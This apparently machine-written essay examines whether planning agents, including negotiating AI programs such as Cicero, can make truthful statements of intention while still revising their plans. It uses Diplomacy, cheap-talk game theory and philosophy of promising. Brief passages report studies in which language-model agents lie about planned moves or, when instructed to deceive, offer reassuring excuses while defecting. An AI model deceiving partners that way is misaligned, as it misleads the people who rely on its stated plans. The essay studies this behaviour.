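# Truthfulness of statements by planning agents whose intentions change over time

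## What can go wrong between saying what one will do and doing it?

A planning agent decides what to do by comparing possible courses of action and their likely results. People and many computer programs plan this way. Agents that depend on one another also talk about their plans. For example, a supplier tells a builder that the bricks will come on Tuesday, and the builder books the bricklayers. When an agent tells another what it is going to do, it makes a statement of intention. The speaker can still change its plan after making the statement, and as it gets new information, another course may look better by the time it acts. Meanwhile, the listener has made its own plans based on the original statement.

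Philosophers and game theorists studied this problem long before anyone could build a machine that had it. It became a practical problem for engineers once programs could negotiate with people in ordinary English, as Meta's program Cicero did in 2022.

### Plan, message, replanning, action

An agent that must act at a deadline has a plan at some earlier time, t. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Cicero, defines the intent behind a message as the actions that sender and recipient would most likely take if no further dialogue occurred. Applied to the speaker alone, this gives a usable definition of the agent's current plan as what it would do if it had to act now, with no more messages and no more thought. A program can have a plan in this sense without making a resolution or having any inner picture of the future.

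Also at time t, the agent sends a message about its plan. It then receives replies, some from third parties, and computes its plan again. This replanning may change the intended action. At the deadline, the agent acts on its current plan.

An observer can test the message in three ways. It was sincere if it matched the speaker's plan at time t, and it was kept if it matched the speaker's action at the deadline. If it did not match the action, the observer can also ask whether the speaker notified the listener early enough for the listener to respond. A statement that was not kept is a broken commitment, whatever the reason. A lie is an insincere statement that the speaker makes in order to give the listener a false belief.

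The first two tests should be applied separately because an agent can break a sincere statement or keep an insincere one. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write down a private plan, announce an action to the group, and then act. When an agent broke its announcement, they classed the deviation as premeditated if the agent had planned the breach beforehand, and as impulsive if it had announced its real plan and then departed from it. Their scheme also covers an agent that planned to deceive but then did what it had announced, thereby keeping an insincere statement.

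### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the research on this problem uses Diplomacy, a board game Allan Calhamer designed in 1954. Seven players each control one Great Power on a map of Europe before the First World War. Below, a country's name refers to the person or program playing it. Thirty-four of the provinces are supply centers. A country may keep one army or fleet for each center it controls, and the first to control 18 wins. According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start.

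Players talk for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They go off in twos and threes and may say anything they wish. Then each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water.

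Support makes talking necessary. All units are equally strong and only one may occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A second unit can give up its own move to add its strength to the attack, even if the attacking unit belongs to another player. But the support order has to name the exact move. If a player supports an army's move from Munich to Silesia and the army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails and the supporting unit has wasted its turn. When units of equal strength try to enter the same province, none of them gets in. Players call this a bounce, though the rulebook term is "standoff".

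In the game Diplomacy, no agreement is binding, not even a written one. The rulebook treats broken promises as so ordinary that it uses a lie to explain blocked moves. Russia tells Germany that it will leave Prussia but orders its army to stay, so two German units lined up to advance behind it cannot move.

Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes, and they reject the idea that it must therefore be worthless. The messages don't change anyone's payoff directly, but listeners' responses to them do. Two properties help a listener decide whether to believe a stated intention. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and self-committing if the listener's belief would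 give the speaker a reason to do what was said. "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties when it comes from a friend who wants to dine with the listener.

Farrell and Rabin's example of two hunters is harder. Each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who announces "stag" and expects to be believed has good reason to follow through, since hunting stag would then yield 9 and hunting rabbits only 8. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also gains from being believed, by getting 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk would not help here, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

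Many offers in Diplomacy are like the stag announcement, because an ally and a traitor would both want the listener to believe them. But unlike the single hunt, Diplomacy has later turns. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* for the current edition warn new players that anyone who lies consistently will end up without willing allies.

### Germany, England and Sweden

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an episode from the game that shows how much a broken agreement can leave unexplained. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea between Norway and Denmark. England proposes that Germany move into Sweden, from which it could later take St. Petersburg from Russia, and offers to support the move. Germany agrees, which the paper treats as equivalent to announcing the move itself, but at the end of the turn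 the German fleet is not in Sweden.

Perhaps Germany simply lied, planning all along to attack Norway but telling England at time t that it would move to Sweden, so that the English fleet would be busy with a useless support order.

Or Germany did mean to go, but later found a better move. Some minutes after the agreement, it comes to see France as a threat to Denmark, replans, and sends the fleet there without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe this case and class it as deception, even though Germany may not have meant to deceive, because England still believes in the agreement and may use its fleet's turn to carry it out. Their use of "deception" is broader than the use of "lie" here. Germany was sincere when it made the statement, but it then failed to either keep it or tell England that the plan had changed.

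A message can also misreport the plan. This would be odd in a person but is ordinary in a program where one part computes the moves and another writes the messages. For example, the planning part could settle on Denmark from the start, and the message could still say Sweden. Brown and colleagues found that Cicero's language model sometimes produced messages that did not match the intents meant to control them, and they built filters to catch such errors. The filters missed some. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement of the program, includes an example in which Cicero contradicts its own earlier request to Italy. A garbled message like this fails the test of sincerity because it does not match the plan, but it is not a lie because the system did not produce it in order to create a false belief.

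Finally, Germany may order the move and fail to complete it. For example, a Russian fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia may also move to Sweden while a Russian army in St. Petersburg attacks the unit in Norway that is supporting Germany. Under the rules, an attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even if the attack fails, so one German fleet faces one Russian fleet and neither enters Sweden. Such collisions are a common problem in the opening. The hobby article *Sweden* argues that Germany gains nothing by blocking Russia from the province, and another, *Ruling Scandinavia*, recommends that Germany assure Russia it can have Sweden.

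Whether Germany kept its word in a standoff depends on whether one compares its announced move with its written order or with the result. Wongkamjan and colleagues use the written order, and by that measure Germany kept its word. A player who mistakenly writes "Denmark" instead of "Sweden" breaks the commitment by accident, because a legal order must stand even if it was written in error.

| Why the fleet is not in Sweden | Sincere? | Kept? | Could Germany notify England in time? |
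|---|---|---|---|
| Germany never meant to go | No | No | Yes, but a warning would spoil the deception |
| Germany found a better move later | Yes | No | Yes, if it replans before the talks end |
| The message misreported the plan | No, by accident | No | Only if Germany notices the error |
| Germany could not carry out the move | Yes | The order yes, the result no; after a slip of the pen, neither | No; the failure shows only when players reveal their orders |

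England can check the table's "kept" column by comparing Germany's message with its later orders, but it can't see Germany's plan at time t. An order for Denmark could result from a lie, a change of mind, a garbled message or a mistake in writing the order. England loses about as much this turn in each case, but the cause affects how far it should trust Germany next turn, and England can infer almost nothing about the cause from the order alone. Germany can explain afterwards, but Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a player might also write "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" to cover a deliberate breach.

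Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, built this ambiguity into an experiment. Pairs of language-model agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. In every round, the game had a 10 percent chance of flipping an agent's chosen action, and the partner saw only the result. After a mutual defection, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. Agents instructed to deceive used messages to reassure their partners and make excuses while they kept defecting. Explanations after the event therefore help honest agents recover, but deceptive agents can give them just as easily. The value of a notice sent before the deadline doesn't depend on trust in the same way, because once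 England hears that the German fleet may not come, it can give its own fleet something else to do.

### Why researchers use Diplomacy

For decades, the game Diplomacy has served as a benchmark for programs that deal with several other agents. Early programs negotiated in fixed codes, proposing an alliance or a particular order from a set list. The game was attractive partly because it was difficult. Meta describes it as "a game about people rather than pieces", in which a program that cannot recognize a bluff soon loses.

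Diplomacy is useful for studying truthfulness because players talk freely about a small world with exact rules, and every turn ends in written orders that a researcher can compare with the messages. A record of what players planned is usually missing. Wongkamjan and colleagues added one by having human players enter their planned moves before each round of talks and by logging Cicero's computed intents. This gave them a record of plan, message and action for both. Online play also provides a large amount of data. Brown and colleagues trained Cicero on 40,408 games containing nearly 13 million messages.

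The tests above work best on statements as definite as "I will move to Sweden", but many statements are less definite. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators go through 8,878 utterances from the game, and 4,412 contained no intended move ("Lemme think about your idea"). A player can also mislead an ally for several turns by talking of friendship without ever naming a province.

### Why not forbid replanning?

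Preventing agents from changing their minds would do most of them more harm than good, even if a change of mind is why Germany let England down. A plan depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, which go out of date as the agent and others act. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) calls this plan drift, and concludes that the expected benefit of a new plan grows with time and after surprises.

Revising a plan during a task can greatly improve an agent's success rate. In *PilotRL* (2025), a language-model agent worked through tasks in a simulated environment and revised its plan after every step, every two steps or every five. Revising every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by 14.96 percent, and the agent also took its longest routes on that schedule. In *GAVEL* (2026), two small language models succeeded on 21.8 and 41.2 percent of long tasks when they wrote one plan and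 carried it out. They succeeded on 55.4 and 76.4 percent when the system reported failures in the plan and let them replan.

More replanning is not always better. On 158 hard web tasks, *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that fixed plans gave more consistent results than plans that a single agent revised as it went. The revising agents often fell into loops, lost track of their progress or ticked off subtasks they had not finished. Findings like this support limiting how often agents replan. The controller in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) enforces a minimum gap between replanning calls and keeps each new plan in place for a set number of steps, though it does not hold an agent to a plan that has stopped working. The pressure to revise will not ease as planning takes fewer resources. In the model of *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), an agent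 that can replan without using any resources, and that cares only about the quality of its plan, replans at nearly every disturbance unless changing the plan carries a penalty.

In that model, the penalty for changing plans is the work of coordinating again, and if replanning takes no work, nothing else keeps the agent to its plan. The experiments with language models described above measure how well an agent does at its own task, but not the harm to a partner who was relying on the old plan. In Diplomacy, though, a ban on replanning would also defeat the purpose of talking. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' account of the Sweden episode, Germany planned to move to the North Sea until England persuaded it to go to Sweden instead. Germany could make that agreement only because it could replan, and it replanned again when it turned to Denmark.

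A narrower rule might let Germany change its plan until it announces a move, then hold it to that move. But Germany is bargaining with six other players at once, and its first commitment about the fleet would fix the fleet's move before the other players had spoken. The rule would also prevent only breaches caused by a change of mind. Germany could still lie about a plan it never changes, and a garbled message or a Russian fleet in the way would leave England just as badly placed.

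## Can an agent that may change its plans avoid statements that turn out false?

An agent can avoid making false statements about its future by saying nothing about it. But if it tells a partner something definite enough to use and stays free to replan, in most situations it can't guarantee that its statement won't turn out false, because it may later find a better action than the one it named and take it. The effect of a change of plan also depends on how the statement was worded. Germany could have told England "I intend to move to Sweden", "I will move to Sweden" or "I promise to move to Sweden", and its later switch to Denmark affects each of these differently.

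### Intending, predicting and promising

"I will" can introduce a forecast or an intention, and the words alone do not show which. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished them by the justification a speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with "I am going to fail this exam". A student who says so because she has failed every other exam in the course is making a forecast based on evidence. A student who says so because she wants to annoy her parents is expressing an intention and giving a reason for failing. Germany's "I will move to Sweden" also expresses an intention. Sweden opens the way to St. Petersburg, which is a reason to go there but not evidence that the fleet will go. That reason can stop justifying the move before the deadline, even if Germany judged everything correctly when it spoke.

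Anscombe also noted that "I will" can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker doesn't carry out the intention. These correspond to the tests of sincerity and keeping, and a speaker who changes its mind fails only the test of keeping. "I intend to move to Sweden" is safer because it describes the speaker's plan at time t, and that description stays true even if the fleet ends up elsewhere. Anscombe grants that "the intention itself can be complete" even if a man changes his mind and does nothing, but she resists the conclusion that we should study intentions by looking only into people's minds.

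Her best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper corrects his basket. A shopper who changes his mind and crosses butter off his list has made no mistake in either the list or the basket. But if he read the list aloud before leaving, someone at home may already have heated the oven for a cake that needs the butter. Germany's change of plan similarly leaves England relying on a plan that Germany has dropped.

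Saying "I promise" gives the listener a claim on the speaker, which merely describing a plan or forecasting an action does not. A change of plan therefore breaks the promise, though it would be odd to call the act of promising false. On the standard view, found in J. L. Austin and John Searle, a promise is sincere only if the speaker intends to do what it promises. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, argues that the speaker must also believe it will do it. He holds that "I promise to come" and "I will come, I promise" make the same promise. The second asserts "I will come", and nobody can sincerely assert what they do not believe. If he is right, every promise includes a statement that a change of plan can make false.

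Even "I intend to" may commit the speaker to a belief about what they will do. Marušić counts Paul Grice (*Intention and Uncertainty*, Proceedings of the British Academy, 1973) among the philosophers who hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Donald Davidson denied this, though he accepted that a sincere "I will do it" can require the belief. The dispute matters for an agent that can estimate how often it changes its plans, because on Grice's view an agent that thinks it may well drop a plan does not fully intend to carry it out. A program's current plan, as defined earlier, requires no such belief, so a program can report the plan accurately while expecting to revise it. It should then choose words that a listener will not take for a forecast.

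People face a similar difficulty when they promise something they may well fail to do. Marušić imagines a smoker who decides to quit and tells her friends. She has read that most people who quit need several attempts, and nothing about her suggests she will be an exception. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence, but if she doesn't, her announcement is insincere. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić answers that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it.

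That answer suits the smoker better than it suits Germany. If she relapses, she will probably still have all her reasons for quitting. Germany expects to drop Sweden only if it finds a better reason to go somewhere else. Its present reasons for choosing Sweden therefore cannot settle whether it will go there, unless it also has a reason to disregard some of what it learns later.

Beddor argues in *Moorean Promises* for a stricter standard, that one should promise only what one knows one will do. He starts from the absurdity of saying "I'll water your plants, but I might not do so", and reports that speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find similar sentences just as odd. He also cites talks in February 1973 in which Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise a faster removal of landmines, and Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know." By this standard,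 an agent that expects to replan several times should seldom promise a specific action, or even say without qualification that it will take it. But Beddor adds that a promise made without the required knowledge is still a promise, so the listener is still entitled to what was promised.

One objection to distinguishing these verbs is that listeners rely on all three phrases in the same way. England's fleet gives up its turn to support the move whether Germany said "intend", "will" or "promise". Roman law also treated some of the phrases alike. In a list from the jurist Gaius that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, the exchange "Will you do? I will do" creates an obligation just as "Do you promise? I promise" does. Both sides in those formal exchanges knew that the answer would create an obligation, but Beddor points out that a plain "I will" can also amount to a promise in ordinary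 talk.

The objection shows that a weaker verb protects the listener only if the listener notices it and therefore relies less on the statement. An agent that says "I intend to" because the phrase will stay true, while counting on its partner to hear "I will", misleads its partner without saying anything false.

### What may lie behind an announcement

Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, approach promises from the listener's side. They want a theory that covers machines as well as people, so they count any intention that becomes known beyond its owner as a promise, whatever words the owner used. They even count the colored bands on a resistor as a promise of a certain resistance. This sense of "promise" is wider than the one used here, since it need not give the listener any moral claim. It suits their purpose because other agents form expectations from what they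 hear and cannot inspect the intention behind it.

They then sort announced intentions into five classes by what actually lies behind them. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the German fleet.

| Class | What lies behind the announcement | "I will move to Sweden" |
|---|---|---|
| Real | A settled commitment to do it | Germany has decided on Sweden, and only something serious would change that |
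| Incidental | An intention held when speaking, without commitment | Sweden is the best move Germany has found so far |
| Indifferent | No matching intention, and no conflicting one | Germany agrees before giving the fleet any thought |
| Deceptive | A hidden intention that conflicts with it | Germany has already decided to attack Norway |
| Invalid | A mismatch that every observer can notice | The fleet is somewhere from which it cannot reach Sweden |

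Real and incidental intentions are both sincere, and on the day of the announcement England could not tell them apart even if it could read Germany's current plan. They differ in how likely they are to change when new information arrives. A program that computes its best move and reports it will mostly announce incidental intentions, because it would drop that move if it found a better one. An indifferent intention is not sincere, but it does not hide another plan. Garbled messages fit the scheme poorly, because there is a conflicting intention behind them and they would therefore count as deceptive in Bergstra and Burgess's terms, even though they are not lies.

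### How often sincere statements fail

A simple model shows how fast incidental intentions fail. Suppose Germany sincerely announces the move to Sweden, then replans n times before the deadline. Each time, there is a chance q that it changes the fleet's order. The original order survives one round of replanning with probability 1 − q, and all n rounds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that the statement turns out false is therefore

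1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If Germany has a 5 percent chance (q) of changing its plan at each round of replanning, it will break about 40 percent of such statements over ten rounds, even though it has told no lies.

| Chance of a change at each round | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

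The formula assumes that the chance of a change is the same in every round, whatever happened before, and that an agent never returns to a plan it has dropped. Real agents sometimes do return to their first plan. If Germany had only two options and a 5 percent chance of switching between them in each round, then after ten rounds there would be about a 33 percent chance that it was not set to move to Sweden. This is lower than the formula's 40 percent, but England would still be unwise to treat the move as certain. Marušić remarks that a 0.66 chance of a train being on time is too low to justify simply believing that it will be.

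To bring failures down to 5 percent over ten rounds, Germany would have to cut the chance of a change at each round to about half a percent. It could instead wait to make the announcement until after eight of the ten rounds. With only two rounds left, the chance of failure drops to just under 10 percent, but England has less time to adjust its orders, and anyone who depends on England has even less.

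### What it costs to say less

An agent that knows these odds could avoid false statements by keeping quiet until it acts, but it and its partners would lose whatever they could have gained by coordinating. In the dinner example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto each get 3 if they meet at one of three equally good restaurants and nothing if they go to different ones. If they choose among the three at random without talking, they meet one time in three and average 1 each. They would also get 1 each if they followed a custom of meeting at the worse diner by the station. If one of them says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and both go there, each gets 3, which is 2 more than they get on average without talking.

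A vaguer statement keeps some of that value. Germany might say only that it won't attack Norway. If one in five of its changes of plan would send the fleet there, the statement has about a 1 percent chance of turning out false each round, or 10 percent over ten rounds instead of 40. England learns that Norway is safe from the German fleet, but not whether to support a move to Sweden. Vagueness can also make a statement easier to believe. Farrell and Rabin describe a result of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about a speaker who wants to exaggerate slightly, such as a job applicant describing her ability. The employer would discount an exact claim, and she would inflate it to compensate. If she chooses among a few broad claims instead, she can stay honest, because the next claim up would get her a job that is too demanding for her.

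"I'll try" is a special kind of vague statement. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, hold that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise to try instead of promising to succeed. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, objects that when an action is entirely up to the speaker, promising to try presents a choice as though it were a matter of luck. Both points apply to the German fleet. Germany can't control whether a Russian fleet also moves to Sweden, so "I'll try to get there" fairly warns England that there may be a standoff. But it doesn't adequately warn England that Germany may change its mind, because England will take it to mean that Germany is at least certain to order the move.

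If Germany can foresee what would change its mind, it can state a condition, such as "I will move to Sweden unless France threatens Denmark." This stays true if France threatens Denmark and Germany sends its fleet there instead. But it tells England, and anyone England talks to, where Germany feels weak. England also has to be able to see whether the condition holds, or Germany can invoke it at will. Germany also won't foresee every cause of a change. If its conditions cover half of the likely causes, the chance of failure over ten rounds falls only from 40 percent to about 22. A condition broad enough to cover every cause, such as "unless I find something better", can't fail, but England then has to guess how likely Germany is to change its plan.

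Germany could give the odds and say that there is a 60 percent chance it will move to Sweden. Neither outcome would prove this false. One can only check it against many 60 percent statements, to see whether Germany follows through on about 60 in every 100. But a partner may need more certainty than Germany can honestly offer. Suppose that supporting the move is worth 3 to England if Germany makes it and nothing if it doesn't, while using the English fleet elsewhere is worth a certain 2. Supporting at 60 percent is worth 1.8 on average, so England declines. A flat "I will" would have won England's support but left England worse off on average. England's refusal also makes Sweden less attractive to Germany, so the 60 percent is out of date. Germany should therefore estimate the odds given the reply it expects.

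### What it costs to be bound

An agent can also make its statement true by giving up the freedom to do anything else. Suppose that plan A is worth 10 to it. There is a 0.2 chance that news will arrive that cuts the value of A to 6 and makes another plan, B, worth 14. A free agent switches to B if the news comes, and expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8.

An agent bound to A expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

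Binding itself to A therefore lowers the agent's expected value by 1.6, the chance of the news multiplied by the 8 it would have gained by switching. If the partner won't rely on an agent that is still free to switch, binding is worthwhile only if the partner's reliance raises A's value by more than 1.6.

An agent gives up more by binding itself when its plans are more likely to change, which is also when its plain statements are less reliable. At the 40 percent chance of change found above for ten rounds of replanning, and with the same values at stake, it would give up 3.2.

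An agent loses less from a binding agreement if it can get out of it. As Beddor notes, someone who receives a promise can release the speaker from it. Suppose the partner would lose 3 if the agent abandoned A, and will release it in exchange for a payment of 3. When the news comes, the agent pays, switches to B and keeps 11. Its expected payoff is now 10.2, so it loses 0.6 from the agreement instead of 1.6, and the partner is no worse off. But the agent's statement that it would do A still turns out false. To avoid this, it would have to say from the start that it will either do A or pay.

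All of this assumes that something can hold the agent to its word, such as a court, a deposit or a program that blocks other orders. Diplomacy has no such mechanism, so players must rely on statements that the speaker will still want to honor when it is time to act.

### When being believed changes the plan

In the model of repeated replanning, outside news upsets the plan, but announcing a plan can also upset it, even without news. Suppose an attacker can strike north or south and succeeds only where the defender is absent. The attacker plans to strike north and says so. If the defender believes this and moves its army north, the attacker now does better to strike south, so a sincere statement becomes false because the defender believed it. If the defender anticipates this and guards the south, the attacker can strike north, and the statement comes true only because the defender didn't believe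 it.

Even a sincere attacker can't safely announce here which target it will choose. If the two targets are equally valuable, it can truthfully say that it will choose by tossing a coin. The defender can't exploit that, and the attacker has no reason to depart from it, but the defender learns almost nothing useful. The attacker can also share its real plan with an ally whose support it needs, but it can keep to that plan only as long as the ally doesn't reveal it to the defender.

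These announcements fail because they are not self-committing, meaning that an attacker who is believed has no reason to follow through. Farrell and Rabin note that a message is self-committing when the announced action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is the best reply to the other's. Susan going to Eatery 2 and Roberto joining her is such an equilibrium, but striking north at a defended position is not.

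Roberto can test whether Susan's message that she is going to Eatery 2 is self-signaling and whether it is self-committing. It is self-signaling if she would want him to believe it when it is true, but not when she is going somewhere else. It is self-committing if thinking that he believed it would give her a reason to go.

A promise to work hard on a joint project can fail both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners, Susan and Roberto, get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, and she earns more by slacking whether or not he believes her. If only payoffs matter, her promise gives him no reason to expect her to work hard.

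The stag hunt is the difficult case, because an announcement of "stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling. Artemis, one of the hunters, would want her partner Calliope to believe the announcement whether or not Artemis meant to hunt stag. Robert Aumann's doubts about talk in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) rest on this point. In a passage quoted in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, he writes that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

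Farrell and Rabin are more hopeful. They note that people start with the ordinary meaning of words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less than theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment, people who could talk first gained more from trade than was theoretically possible for purely self-interested bargainers. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. Experiments also support Aumann. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found that the effect of communication depended on the payoffs, and that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as both hunters do. So talk can help in a stag hunt, but Calliope should ask what Artemis gains by being believed.

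Replanning makes the hunters' problem worse, even if Artemis is honest. Calliope gains 1 by hunting stag rather than rabbits if Artemis also hunts stag, and loses 7 if Artemis doesn't. She should therefore hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that Artemis will too. Suppose Calliope knows that Artemis is sincere but has a 5 percent chance of changing her mind each time she replans. The chance that Artemis still means to hunt stag is about 90 percent after two rounds of replanning and under 86 percent after three, which is too low for Calliope to act on even an honest announcement.

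Repeated dealings can strengthen the speaker's reasons to keep its word. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each will return to high output once the other cheats, and both care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that planned to cheat would also want its rival to believe the proposal, because the cheating firm would profit until the rival reacted. The proposal would become self-signaling if the punishment left the cheating firm worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

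When two agents both announce plans, they can make their statements false by trying to accommodate each other. Suppose Susan says "Eatery 1" while Roberto says "Eatery 2". If each then switches to suit the other, they still fail to meet, and both statements turn out false. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people dodging the same way on a sidewalk. Further talk solves the problem if neither cares which restaurant they choose. If they prefer different restaurants, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) shows that talk can achieve partial but not complete coordination, even when the conflict is small.

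The basic tests of credibility also suit a single message better than a long negotiation. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, show that several standard ways of deciding which messages to believe no longer apply if the listener may hear more messages later, as is nearly always the case in a negotiation. A message can also stop being self-committing after the agent sends it, because circumstances change. If Artemis finds a field so full of rabbits that hunting them alone would bring her 10, she no longer has a reason to hunt stag, even if Calliope fully believes that she will.

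We can use the bound agent's figures to calculate how much a partner's belief must be worth to prevent this. Suppose the partner's reliance adds v to the value of plan A if the agent carries it out. After the bad news, A is worth 6 + v and B is worth 14, so the agent keeps its word voluntarily only if v is more than 8. A partner who knows that v is above 8 can rely on a plain statement. If v is less than 1.6, the agent does better to stay free and say that it may change its plan. Between 1.6 and 8, the agent would choose in advance to be bound, because the partner won't otherwise rely on it, but after the bad news it would rather break the agreement. In that range, an agent that decides afresh at every step by comparing only each plan's future value can't make a believable promise unless something outside its calculation holds it to its word.

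## How firmly should a planning agent hold to its intentions?

A sincere statement of intention stays accurate only as long as the speaker keeps the plan behind it. In the model of repeated replanning, the chance of a change at each round, q, was taken as given. In practice, an agent's designer has a good deal of control over q, by deciding how often the agent reopens a settled question and how much better an alternative must look before the agent switches. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied these choices since the 1980s, though mostly for their effect on the agent's own success.

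### Plans as a limit on deliberation

Work on this subject starts with the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of partial plans that the agent fills in as it goes (Bratman 1987). Germany may decide to move a fleet to Sweden before it knows who will support the move or where the fleet will go next. Even this incomplete plan gives Germany a problem to solve, since it now has to find support. The plan also rules out options, so Germany need not consider an offer that would send the same fleet to the North Sea.

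Under Bratman's (2016) three norms, an agent's plans should be consistent with one another, include the means to their ends, and be stable over time. An agent can meet the first two norms at every moment and still change plans every hour, so a listener depends mainly on the third. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman holds that once you adopt a plan, "you need a special reason to give it up".

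One argument for stable intentions is that thinking takes time. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines a design for an agent with limited resources, in which a major role of plans is to reduce the amount of further reasoning the agent must do. The agent screens out options that conflict with its plans before weighing them in detail, unless a quick check marks an option as important enough to consider anyway. If the check lets few options through, the agent's plans are more stable and its statements about them stay true longer, but it misses more opportunities.

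Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering. It needs habits instead, and a habit of leaving settled questions alone can lead to better results overall even if it sometimes leads to a worse action. This defense of stability doesn't cover a case that matters to England, where Germany has already noticed the French threat and seen that Denmark is the better move. Germany has then already done the thinking that the habit was meant to save. Its limited resources would justify not searching for alternatives to Sweden, but they are a poor reason to ignore one it has already found.

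### When may an agent drop a goal?

Bratman's "special reason" leaves open which reasons count. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a 1990 article, answered with a formal definition of a persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets it out in symbols. In a shorter notation, let G stand for "the agent has the goal that p become true later" and B(…) for "the agent believes that …". The agent has a persistent goal p when

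G ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)) before ¬G].

In the first two parts, the agent wants p and believes that p is false now. The last part is the commitment that the agent must keep the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true (the box means "always"). The agent can't drop the goal just because it finds something better. If Germany has a persistent goal of getting its fleet into Sweden, it can't drop that goal when Denmark is threatened, because Sweden is still within reach.

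Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent "fanatically" committed, and their slightly different definition allows a third reason for dropping a goal. The agent may hold its goal relative to a condition q (a statement here, unrelated to the chance q), and may drop the goal when it comes to believe that q is false. Usually q is a larger goal, but it could also be a statement such as "France is not threatening Denmark". If Germany wants Sweden in order to reach St. Petersburg, it may give up on Sweden once it no longer wants St. Petersburg.

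Germany can tell England the condition q on which its goal depends by saying "I will move to Sweden unless France threatens Denmark." If it says only "I will move to Sweden," it is sincere, but England takes the commitment to be firmer than it is.

On this account, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. An agent that does the intended action by accident has therefore not carried out its intention.

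The definition only limits when an agent may drop a goal. Creel discusses Cohen and Levesque's theorem about an agent that has a persistent goal p, is never wrong when it believes p, and will not come to believe that p is impossible before it drops the goal. Under those conditions, p eventually comes true. The proof assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent must drop p at some point. It may do so only if it believes that p is true or that p is impossible. The conditions exclude the second belief, so the agent believes p, and since it is never wrong about this, p is true.

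Creel reports Munindar Singh's objection that this proof doesn't require anyone to act. Singh imagined having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never concludes that this is impossible and always judges correctly whether it has happened, the theorem implies that Kohl will be on the summit, even if neither of them tries to get him there. Singh partly blamed the assumption about dropping goals, which doesn't properly rule out endless procrastination.

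A goal with no date is also a problem for the listener, because the speaker can keep the goal and still break its statement. Germany could send its fleet to Denmark this turn, contrary to what it told England, while keeping a persistent goal of reaching Sweden someday.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, let a designer choose the rule for dropping an intention. They treat belief, desire and intention (BDI) as three separate attitudes, and picture the future as a tree whose branches are the agent's options. An agent's intentions correspond to the branches it has committed to trying, and its commitment strategy determines how long it must keep those intentions.

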